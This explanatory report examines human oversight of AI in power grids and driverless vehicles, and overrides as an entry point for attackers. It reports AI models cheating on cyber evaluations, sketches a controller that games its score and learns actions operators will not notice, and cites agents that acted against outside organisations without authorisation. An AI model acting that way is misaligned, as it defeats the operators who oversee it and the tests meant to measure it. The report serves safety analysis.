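Some apparent successes may also be misleading. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can complete it without showing the skill the test is meant to measure.

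### AI that exceeds its instructions

Operators can also lose control without an attacker, if an AI system acts in ways they did not intend or authorise. One possible cause is a badly specified goal. Suppose a grid controller loses 10 points for every minute that a line is overloaded, and 1 point for every megawatt-hour of electricity that customers go without. A line will be 20 MW over its limit for an hour. The controller has three options:

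| Action | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Leave the line overloaded | 600 |
| Pay power stations to change their output | 50 |
| Disconnect 20 MW of customers | 20 |

The controller disconnects the customers because this gives the best score. Engineers would probably notice such an obvious error before using the controller, and could fix it by deducting many more points for disconnections. They might overlook something less obvious, such as wear on a transformer or a reserve that the grid will need the next day. If they also deduct points whenever an operator overrides the controller, training could favour actions that operators are unlikely to notice in time.

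Excess permissions can turn a small mistake into a large one. For example, an agent might review requests to take power lines out of service, as in California, but also be able to edit the final schedule. If a manager asked it to resolve all conflicts by morning, it might cancel an outage that a repair crew needs. Locks and earthing at the site should still protect the crew, but the repair would be late. If the agent could only recommend changes, a reviewer could reject the cancellation.

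An agent with permission to update a whole fleet of driverless taxis could likewise disable thousands of them with a faulty fix before anyone noticed. If it had access to only one car, the same fix could disable only that car. Restricting the agent's access in this way is stronger protection than telling it to change only one car.

Several controllers can also cause trouble together, even if each works properly alone. Suppose a grid is short of power by d megawatts, and n controllers each add 80 per cent of the shortage they see, unaware of the others. The shortage at the next step is

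d′ = (1 − 0.8n)d

A negative value means that the grid has too much power, which the controllers then try to reduce. Starting from a shortage of 100 MW, the results are:

| Step | One controller (MW) | Two controllers (MW) | Three controllers (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | −60 | −140 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 196 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −21.6 | −274.4 |

With three controllers, every correction makes the next imbalance larger. In a real grid, the equipment's limits would cap the swings. Engineers normally prevent such swings by dividing the correction among the controllers. The risk is greater when different companies install controllers without coordinating them.

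An operator could end these swings by switching off any one of the three controllers. Switching off all three would leave the grid with whatever imbalance it had at that moment. But the operator would first have to realise that the controllers were the cause, which would be hard because each one's log would show a sensible response to the shortage it detected.

In 2026, AI agents in several cybersecurity tests, including one at AISI, acted against real outside organisations without authorisation. The public accounts describe effects on computer systems but none on physical equipment.

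### What is observed and what is inferred

Investigators have documented loss of view, loss of control and interference with a safety system in working infrastructure. They have also documented attackers using AI, but the attackers in Monterrey did not reach the control system, and the American agencies describe only preparation for attacks. AI has completed an attack on an industrial network only in simulation. The idea that AI in a grid or fleet could escape its operators' control without an attacker is based on reasoning from simple models and on how agents have behaved in office-style computer systems.

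The public record probably leaves out some cases. The attack on the Polish heating plant came to light only because investigators were already looking into similar events, and repairs had erased much of the evidence. A company that restores its equipment quickly and finds a plausible ordinary cause has little reason to look further. An AI controller's mistake would be at least as easy to miss, especially if the company replaced or retrained the model before anyone saved a copy.

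## What a human supervisor catches, misses and gets wrong

A person who supervises an AI can correct its errors, but can also override a correct command. Whether the power to intervene reduces harm therefore depends on how often the person does each, and on how much harm the corrections prevent and the mistaken overrides cause.

### Comparing the harm prevented with the harm caused

A simple test compares the two for an average AI command. It needs seven quantities, shown here with invented values. Harm can be measured in any unit, such as thousands of euros.

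| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's command is wrong | 0.0001 |
| L | Harm if nobody corrects a wrong command | 10,000 |
| s | Chance that the person corrects a wrong command in time | 0.6 |
| f | Chance that the person overrides a sound command | 0.001 |
| M | Harm from overriding a sound command | 100 |
| q | Chance that an attacker misuses the override | 0.00001 |
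| K | Harm from that misuse | 20,000 |

An override reduces the expected harm if

p·s·L > (1 − p)·f·M + q·K

The left side is the harm the person prevents, here 0.0001 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 0.6. The right side is the harm the override causes, about 0.1 from mistakes and 0.2 from attackers. That total of 0.3 is less than 0.6, so the override is worth having.

Over a million commands, the AI would be wrong 100 times and the person would correct 60 of those errors. The person would also override about 1,000 sound commands, or 17 for every error corrected. The override still pays, because an uncorrected error does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken override. But modest changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

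| Change | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | Helps |
| False screens cut s to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Harms |
| f rises to 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Harms |
| The AI errs a tenth as often | 0.06 | 0.3 | Harms |
| s falls to 0.1, but the AI errs ten times as often | 1.0 | 0.3 | Helps |

With the other values unchanged, the override helps as long as s is above 0.3. Falsified screens could push s below that level by hiding most of the errors from the operator. But the same false data might also mislead the AI, as in the last row, and it would then make so many more errors that even an operator who caught one in ten would be useful. The override would stop helping if the false screens also led the operator to override one sound command in 100, because the harm caused would rise to 1.2.

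A more reliable AI weakens the case for an override because there are fewer errors to correct, while the supervisor can still make mistakes and attackers can still exploit the override. The test treats a correction as all or nothing, but a driver who brakes late may still reduce an injury. The values of q and K depend on how well the override itself is secured. The evidence on s and f comes mostly from driving and laboratory experiments, and it is a better guide to what raises or lowers them than to their values in a control room.

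### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

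Some drivers also take much longer than the average. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 12, the average is 3 seconds, but a car that allows 4 seconds still gives one driver in ten too little time. Liang and colleagues found that real takeover times are skewed this way, and they warn against designing for the average. In one experiment they report, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, where a late response is more likely to cause a collision.

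Liang and colleagues conclude that asking the driver to take over earlier improves the outcome up to a point, after which more time makes it worse. A driver who sees no reason for a very early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, which they call promising but in need of further study.

A car that an attacker has deceived may not issue a takeover request. If a laser has removed a pedestrian from its lidar data, the car registers the road as empty, and the driver has to notice the danger unprompted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides evidence on how drivers intervene without a request. The study collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches.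 It kept 6,206 of them after excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, along with unclear cases.

In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

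The drivers did not necessarily make matters worse, because a gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if left alone. But a driver has to act while there is still some margin to lose.

Wang and Zhou also found some evidence that drivers take over for good reason. Takeovers were more likely when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead more aggressively than the study's model of human braking predicted. The drivers used openpilot, an open-source driving system, either to control their cars or to record the cars' own automation, so they may know more about automation than most drivers.

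### Watching a system that rarely fails

Quick reactions don't help a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

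| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected the pedestrian, but never correctly identified her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have had the pedestrian in view |
| 2 seconds | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
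| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

Uber had designed the car to leave hard braking to the operator when an emergency exceeded the car's normal limits. It had also switched off the emergency braking built in by the manufacturer, Volvo. Emergency braking therefore depended on one person, who was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

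The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Many of the average takeover times in Liang and colleagues' review are longer than 2 seconds. Even an attentive operator might therefore have braked too late to stop, although she would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

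The investigators attributed the operator's distraction partly to automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it usually works. Earlier in the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. So when an AI errs less often (a lower p), its supervisor also tends to become less likely to catch an error (a lower s). In the invented example, an AI that errs a tenth as often cuts the harm prevented from 0.6 to 0.06, and if the supervisor also becomes half as likely to catch an error, it falls to 0.03.

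Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 other operators who had broken its rule against using a phone, even though supervisors seldom checked video from the cameras facing them. About five months before the crash, the company had also gone from two people in each car to one. The second person had mainly taken notes, but could have spotted the danger or reminded the operator to look up.

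When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it had no results showing how well they worked. Uber had also reduced the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, confined the cars to a one-mile loop and changed the software, so a safe record afterwards would not have shown which change was responsible. In a simulation by Uber, the newer software alone would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

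### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

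Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator settles an industrial process smoothly with a few well-timed changes, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they do not use, so an expert who has only watched the automation for years may perform like a beginner. An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators do not have that long after a power line fails.

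Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a cooling pump is wearing out and the controller runs it faster each day to keep the temperature steady. The operator sees a normal temperature until the pump reaches its maximum speed, and then has to take over a process that is already failing.

Bainbridge proposed regular practice and better alarms. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or train on a simulator if manual control is too risky. Training quick, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator, but a simple one is enough to teach the basic behavior of the process. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as drills for known ones. For instance, a grid operator could rehearse a shift in which a technician at the substation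 contradicts what the screen shows.

Her argument rests on earlier studies of process operators and pilots, and she did not measure how quickly skills fade or how much practice restores them. Swissgrid's operators could plausibly become slower at buying reserve power by hand now that software does it, but her paper gives no basis for estimating how much slower. She did foresee that the automation that works best may need the most spending on training, because it gives its operators the least practice.

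### Harm that people have prevented

Successful interventions are harder to find in the public record than failures, partly because they leave less to investigate. The NTSB, for example, usually doesn't write a report when a driver brakes in time to avoid a pedestrian. Some of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded may well have prevented a collision, but the data cannot show which ones. Estimates of s that rely on accident reports will therefore tend to be too low.

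The response to the December 2025 attack on the smaller Polish heating plant is a well-documented success. The attacker shut the plant down, but staff restored the controllers quickly enough that no customers lost heat. Nobody can be sure how long homes would have stayed warm otherwise, but a long outage in winter would have done real harm.

The staff in Poland had several advantages over the operator in Tempe. They could see that the turbine had stopped, they had minutes rather than seconds to act, and they could reach the controllers in person. The attack was also on conventional automation, and an AI that kept the plant running but gave slightly wrong commands would have been harder to notice.

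When people have too little time to prevent an accident, they can still limit its consequences. In January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle into the path of a driverless Waymo car. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). No person took part in the braking. Afterwards, the NTSB reports, a remote assistance agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

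### When people overrule a better AI

Supervisors sometimes override automation that is working properly. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control. She linked this to how much skill matters to people's confidence and status. Manual control may have kept the operators in practice, but they gave up automation that the plant had presumably installed for good reason.

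Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on mistaken overrides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, much as in a control room where an operator must approve the AI's actions beforehand.

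Vaccaro and colleagues compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at a task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

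Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures give minimum values for s and f. Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 73 right and 27 wrong. The final score was four lower than the AI's, so people must have changed at least four of the 73 right answers to wrong ones, and f was at least 5 per cent. If they also corrected some of the AI's errors, f was higher. With the birds, the final score was 17 higher than the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, and s was at least 63 per cent.

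Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an override is most useful where the operator knows something the AI does not, such as that a town has no power station, and least useful where the operator has the same data and is worse at interpreting them. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so it probably now outperforms people at more tasks, and giving a person the final say probably makes the result worse more often.

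These results do not settle whether human supervision helps with grids or vehicles. The AI in the hotel and bird experiments was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, whereas a supervisor of reliable equipment may wait months for an error. The results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain why. Because the test weighs errors by the harm they do, a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if he or she prevents the rare error that does enormous harm.

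Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's advice, a popular remedy, nor stating the AI's confidence made a significant difference. TenneT's GridOptions shows operators the evidence for and against several options. This may work better than the explanations in those experiments, but TenneT should test whether it does.

Another option is to divide the work so that the AI and the person each do the part they are better at. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show that this approach works.

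### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote agent's mistake can be serious. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas. Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

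The car then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but hit nobody.

The agent's answer led the car to abandon the correct action. Remote assistance is not an override, but this mistake had the same effect as overriding a sound command. M was potentially very large here, since a child might have been crossing. The five other vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars, so drivers at the scene evidently did no better than the agent, although some may have seen the signals and ignored them.

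The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either has the same effect. An agent who saw the bus but could not make out the lights had no obvious way to say so. Separate questions, with "I can't tell" as an answer, would remove that ambiguity.

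Waymo could also require stronger evidence for the car to move than to stay, because waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus delays a few people, while leaving too soon may kill a child. For example, two agents might have to agree before the car passes. If each wrongly answered "No" one time in 100 and their mistakes were independent, both would do so one time in 10,000. But they might look at the same unclear picture and make the same mistake. Both ideas are guesses based on a single incident, but a company could test them cheaply by showing agents recorded scenes and counting the wrong answers.

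We cannot tell from one wrong answer how often agents are wrong, or how often they stop a car from making a mistake. Waymo's software has also made mistakes. Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025, when Waymo recalled its fleet to update the software. The company said a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on.

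Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether that update had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. If the software was still unreliable around school buses in January, it made sense for a car to ask a person, but the answer helps only if the person is more reliable than the software.

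### Too many questions at once in San Francisco

A remote agent's correct answer is of little use if it comes too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

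In its account, Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but does not say how many got stuck. Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Both figures can be true, because a car that waited two minutes and then crossed would count in each.

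The delays also affected people responding to the emergency. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a city official who said dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's evidence supports Waymo's explanation of the cause but shows more disruption than the company's first account suggests.

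Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 40 agents who each answer one request a minute. On an ordinary evening, 20 requests arrive a minute and cars get an answer almost at once. In a blackout, 60 arrive a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. The agents are as fast and accurate as before, but s has fallen sharply because hardly any answers arrive in time.

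Ten more agents would shorten the wait to 12 minutes at first, but the backlog would keep growing. The company would need 20 more to keep up. If the cars instead handled half of the junctions without asking, 30 requests would arrive a minute and the original 40 agents would have time to spare. Waymo chose broadly this remedy. It said it was giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and described the frequent checks as a precaution from the early days of the service.

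However, when a car sends fewer requests for confirmation, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often agents corrected the cars at dark junctions rather than confirmed their decisions, which Waymo's records would show. If almost every answer was a confirmation, the checks added delay but little safety.

Companies can also plan for times when human supervisors cannot keep up. A car that blocks a fire engine should go to the front of the queue, and a car that has waited too long should move somewhere harmless if it can. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition of an acceptable stopping condition needs a minimum standard, citing cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the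 blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. On that view, a company should test its remote assistance with a simulated blackout before it adds more cars, much as an electricity company checks that the grid can withstand the loss of a power station.

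## The override itself as a way in for attackers

An override protects people only if the equipment follows it even when the automation has chosen a different action. Anyone who can send the command can therefore overrule the automation. An attacker who can order a train to brake doesn't need to falsify its sensors or poison the model that processes their data. At the smaller Polish heating plant, for example, the attacker shut down the turbine with the controllers' own stop mode.

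### Why emergency commands often go unchecked

Engineers have often designed emergency commands to work without authenticating the sender, because the commands must work when everything else has failed. A train driver who sees a landslide may be using a borrowed radio, and a power cut may have disabled the computer that checks identities. If the system rejects the driver's warning because of an expired key or a wrong clock, the next train could hit the debris.

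The argument for accepting every emergency stop command without authentication assumes that false stops are rare and happen at random places, but an attacker can send them as often as he likes and choose where the trains stop. The argument compares the harm from blocked genuine stops with the harm from accidental false ones. Suppose a railway's staff send 200 genuine emergency stops a year and faulty authentication would block one in 1,000 of them, or one every five years. If one genuine stop in ten prevents a collision, authentication would cause one extra collision every 50 years, whereas a false stop usually delays trains by only a few minutes.

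Old equipment is another obstacle. Railway devices stay in use for decades, and every train on a line has to respond to the same emergency signal, so a single company can't add authentication on its own.

### False stop commands on railways

Polish railways use an emergency signal called radio-stop. Drivers and dispatchers send it by radio when they notice a danger, and trains that receive it brake automatically without checking who sent it. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Gdańsk. RFE/RL's *Poland Investigates Disruptions To Train Traffic To Ukraine* reports that police arrested two men accused of halting five passenger trains and a cargo train in the north-east. In some cases, people heard the Russian national anthem over the radio.

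The signals continued after the arrests. On 29 August they stopped 25 passenger trains and delayed them by an average of seven minutes, a spokesman for the network operator PKP PLK told TVN24 in *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The spokesman said passengers had not been in danger.

Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) later treated a similar case more seriously. In April 2025, ABW (2025) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who, it said, had been using radio-stop since March 2024 to halt trains on the city's bridges and had risked a large-scale transport disaster. The agency did not explain how such a disaster might have happened, but a train stranded on a bridge is harder to evacuate than one on open track. The arrest came more than a year and a half after the 2023 disruption, so publicity and police attention had not ended the misuse.

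American freight trains have a related weakness. Their brakes depend on the air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train. If something blocks the pipe, the rear cars may not brake. As a backup, the driver can send a radio command to a device on the last car, which applies the brakes from that end.

CISA's advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that every version of this radio protocol has weak authentication. An attacker could send brake commands that stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The attacker couldn't do this over the internet, and as of the September 2025 revision, CISA had received no reports of a real attack of this kind.

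The fault will take time to fix because it is in a standard that several manufacturers share. Siemens, one of them, says no software fix is currently planned. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the existing devices. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

### Suppliers that can switch equipment off

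A supplier may be able to stop equipment it has already sold. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new model from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong can update its bus's software over the mobile network, and this connection reaches the controls for the battery and power supply. VDL's bus cannot receive such updates.

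Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter was more cautious, writing that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable, and it did not describe anyone doing so. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), Yutong denied that anyone could control the buses from China and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. The assurance about steering and brakes does not address Ruter's finding about the power supply. If a bus lost power, the driver could still steer it to the side of the road but couldn't finish the route.

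Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) takes the risk seriously but does not expect an imminent attack. Its consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), points out that modern buses generally share this weakness, whatever their fuel or country of origin. The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly attack Chinese vehicle brands. It is more concerned about concentration. Without new measures, it expects that by 2033 about 60 per cent of Norway's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. One successful attack on a major supplier could then disable much of the fleet, which Norway might need for evacuating civilians or moving soldiers. A supplier could also cause disruption without hacking, by withholding spare parts or service.

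Solar inverters raise the same problem on a larger scale. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, and many connect to the internet for maintenance and updates. Christoph Podewils, secretary general of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, told DW in *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". The council's members would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors.

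SolarPower Europe, a broader industry group, reached a similar conclusion about the capability. Its 2025 report *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, written by the consultancy DNV, describes simulations in which a targeted attack on 3 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity could significantly affect Europe's grid. More than a dozen manufacturers, Western and Chinese, control far more than that. DW puts the capacity of equipment from a handful of Chinese companies alone at over 220 GW, so 3 GW is less than 2 per cent of it. Podewils estimates that major disruption would take roughly 10 GW, which is still under 5 per cent.

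Evidence of hidden access is much weaker. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* quoted two unnamed people who said that some inverters contained undocumented communication devices. Such devices might let someone bypass utilities' firewalls. But Reuters could not determine how many inverters officials had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). Suppliers already have extensive access through the ordinary maintenance connection, so there is reason for concern even without secret devices.

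| Equipment | Evidence that an outsider or supplier could stop it | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Polish trains | Unauthorised signals have stopped trains | Disruption in 2023, and an arrest in 2025 over later stops |
| American freight trains | CISA confirms weak authentication | None reported to CISA by September 2025 |
| Yutong buses in Norway | Ruter found remote access to the power supply | None in Ruter's findings |
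| Chinese solar inverters in Europe | Remote control is an ordinary function | No known use to shut down part of a grid, according to DW in May 2026 |

The absence of known misuse is only mildly reassuring. A government that planned to use such access in a war would have good reason to leave it unused until then. But a supplier that switched off a customer's buses in peacetime would probably lose its export business. Owners therefore have to judge the supplier's likely intentions as well as the equipment, and those intentions can change over the many years a bus or inverter is in service.

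### The link to a driverless car

Attackers may be able to influence driverless cars through remote assistance. A car may act on a false answer from a remote agent, even though the answer is not an override, as a Waymo car did when it passed a school bus in Austin.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by his office, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their agents help the cars. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many opportunities an attacker with access to the link would have. The companies were more open about latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds.

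| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance travelled at 50 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 | 1.4–1.9 |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 6.9 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | 2.1 |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 | 3.5 |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.8 |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | 4.2 |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 | 1.1 |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 4.6 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case delay. A one-way figure covers only part of the delay, because the picture takes time to reach the agent and the answer takes time to travel back. If Waymo's overseas link takes 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres while the picture and answer are in transit. If the agent thinks for two seconds, the car travels another 28 metres. The agent's thinking time therefore matters more than the extra distance to the Philippines,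 where Waymo has agents.

Delay matters less when the car has already stopped to wait for an answer, although a pedestrian may step in front of it before the answer arrives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's agents can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph, a speed at which a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

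Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for instance, said its taxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Markey's office replied that the Austin car had followed unsafe guidance, and asked whether a slow connection had contributed. That seems unlikely, because the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly older picture would probably have shown them too.

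Waymo is the only one of the seven companies investigated with agents overseas, and they make up half of its remote assistance workforce. Markey's office argues that these agents may be subject to foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity rules. The office reports no case of an attacker misusing a remote assistance link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced that he is preparing legislation on the subject, so the investigation also serves a political purpose.

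Even if the cars do reject dangerous advice, this mainly protects them against false instructions to move. A car can check an instruction to proceed against what its sensors detect, but an instruction to pull over nearly always looks safe. Several companies also said that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an agent in time. An attacker might therefore be able to stop the cars by slowing or cutting the connection, without forging any messages.

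### Stopping everything at once

A mass stop could be enough for some attackers, without a vehicle crash or a generator explosion. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis, and about ten break down on an ordinary day. The company has 20 recovery crews that can each move two cars an hour, so they easily cope with ten breakdowns. If an attacker stops all 1,000 taxis in traffic, the same crews need 25 hours to clear the streets, and much longer if the taxis block their way. Ambulances cannot get through, even though every taxi may have stopped where its safety rules allow.

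Simultaneous disconnection is dangerous in a grid for a similar reason. If 3 GW of solar power disconnects evenly over an hour, other power stations have to add 50 MW a minute. If it all disconnects within a second, they have no time to respond, and the grid depends on its fast reserve. Continental Europe's operators together hold about 3 GW of this reserve, so the attack would use up nearly all of it. Another fault soon afterwards could cause a spreading failure like Britain's in 2019.

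At 5 kilowatts per rooftop inverter, 3 GW is about 600,000 homes. Breaking into them one by one would be far too slow, but an attacker might reach them all with one instruction sent through a manufacturer's update system. The instruction could stay inactive in the software until a chosen time.

Whether an override is worth having therefore depends partly on how many units one command can reach. With the invented values in the earlier expected-harm test, the override no longer reduces harm if a single misuse does more than two and a half times the assumed damage. Connecting a stop function to ten times as many vehicles could easily increase the damage that much.

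### An authorised person who means harm

Authentication cannot protect against someone who is entitled to give the command. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

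The autopilot worked correctly and followed the commands of a qualified pilot. The cockpit door also worked as designed. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a person inside could refuse entry even to someone who knew the emergency procedure, in case a hijacker had forced a crew member to reveal it. The same protection kept the captain out of the cockpit, so he could not save the aircraft.

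If people on the ground had had a remote link to take control of the aircraft, they might have prevented the crash. But the link would also have given an attacker, or a malicious employee on the ground, a way to take control of every aircraft that had it. A grid operator or taxi company faces the same difficulty, because a supervisor who can overrule a dangerous operator could also misuse that power.

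### Local physical controls

A control that can only be operated in person limits an attacker to the equipment within reach. For example, someone who presses the emergency button in a bus stops only that bus. A key switch on a controller, like the one that might have prevented the Triton attack, can also block remote changes to the controller's program.

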